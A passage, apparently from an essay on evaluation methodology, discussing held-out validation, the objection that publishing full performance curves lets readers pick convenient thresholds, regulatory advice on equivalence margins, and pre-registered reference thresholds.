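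The fresh cases have to come from the clinic's own work. Akhtyamov tested the gate's accepted changes on cases the gate had not used and found none that made the screening worse. But the two sets were alternate cases from the same simulated stream, and the same rule supplied the answers for both, so Akhtyamov calls the check weak by construction.

### The objection that a curve avoids commitment

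An evaluator who publishes a full curve never has to say whether the system is good enough, and readers can pick whichever threshold suits them. A salesperson can quote the 40-minute rate to one customer and the 5-minute improvement to another, and a manager who has already decided to buy can find a threshold at which the product passes.

European drug regulators have tried to limit this kind of choice. Campbell and Gustafson quote the regulators' advice on a trial with planned equivalence limits of 0.80 and 1.25, where 1 means no difference. If the confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15, the researchers may claim the narrower range. If it runs from 0.75 to 1.20, they may not widen the limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson point out that under this advice, researchers benefit from planning the widest margin they can and narrowing it later.

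Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing a few reference thresholds before the test and stating a conclusion at each, as the ArriveBy report does. Because 20 minutes was one of its reference thresholds, the report had to recommend that offices stay with version 2.0. Readers can still use other thresholds, but anyone who quotes the 40-minute rate has to explain why neither reference threshold suits their purpose.

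A threshold fixed in advance can still be wrong, as the ximelagatran trials showed. A report should therefore mark thresholds chosen in advance, which commits the evaluator to them, and include the full curve, so that critics who reject those thresholds can see the results at their own. Marked thresholds are less useful when the evaluator knows of no users, because they are then only conventions, and the report should say so. An evaluator also cannot stop a buyer from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the curve, but the buyer's organisation can, by requiring staff to write down the threshold and the acceptable rate before they open the results.
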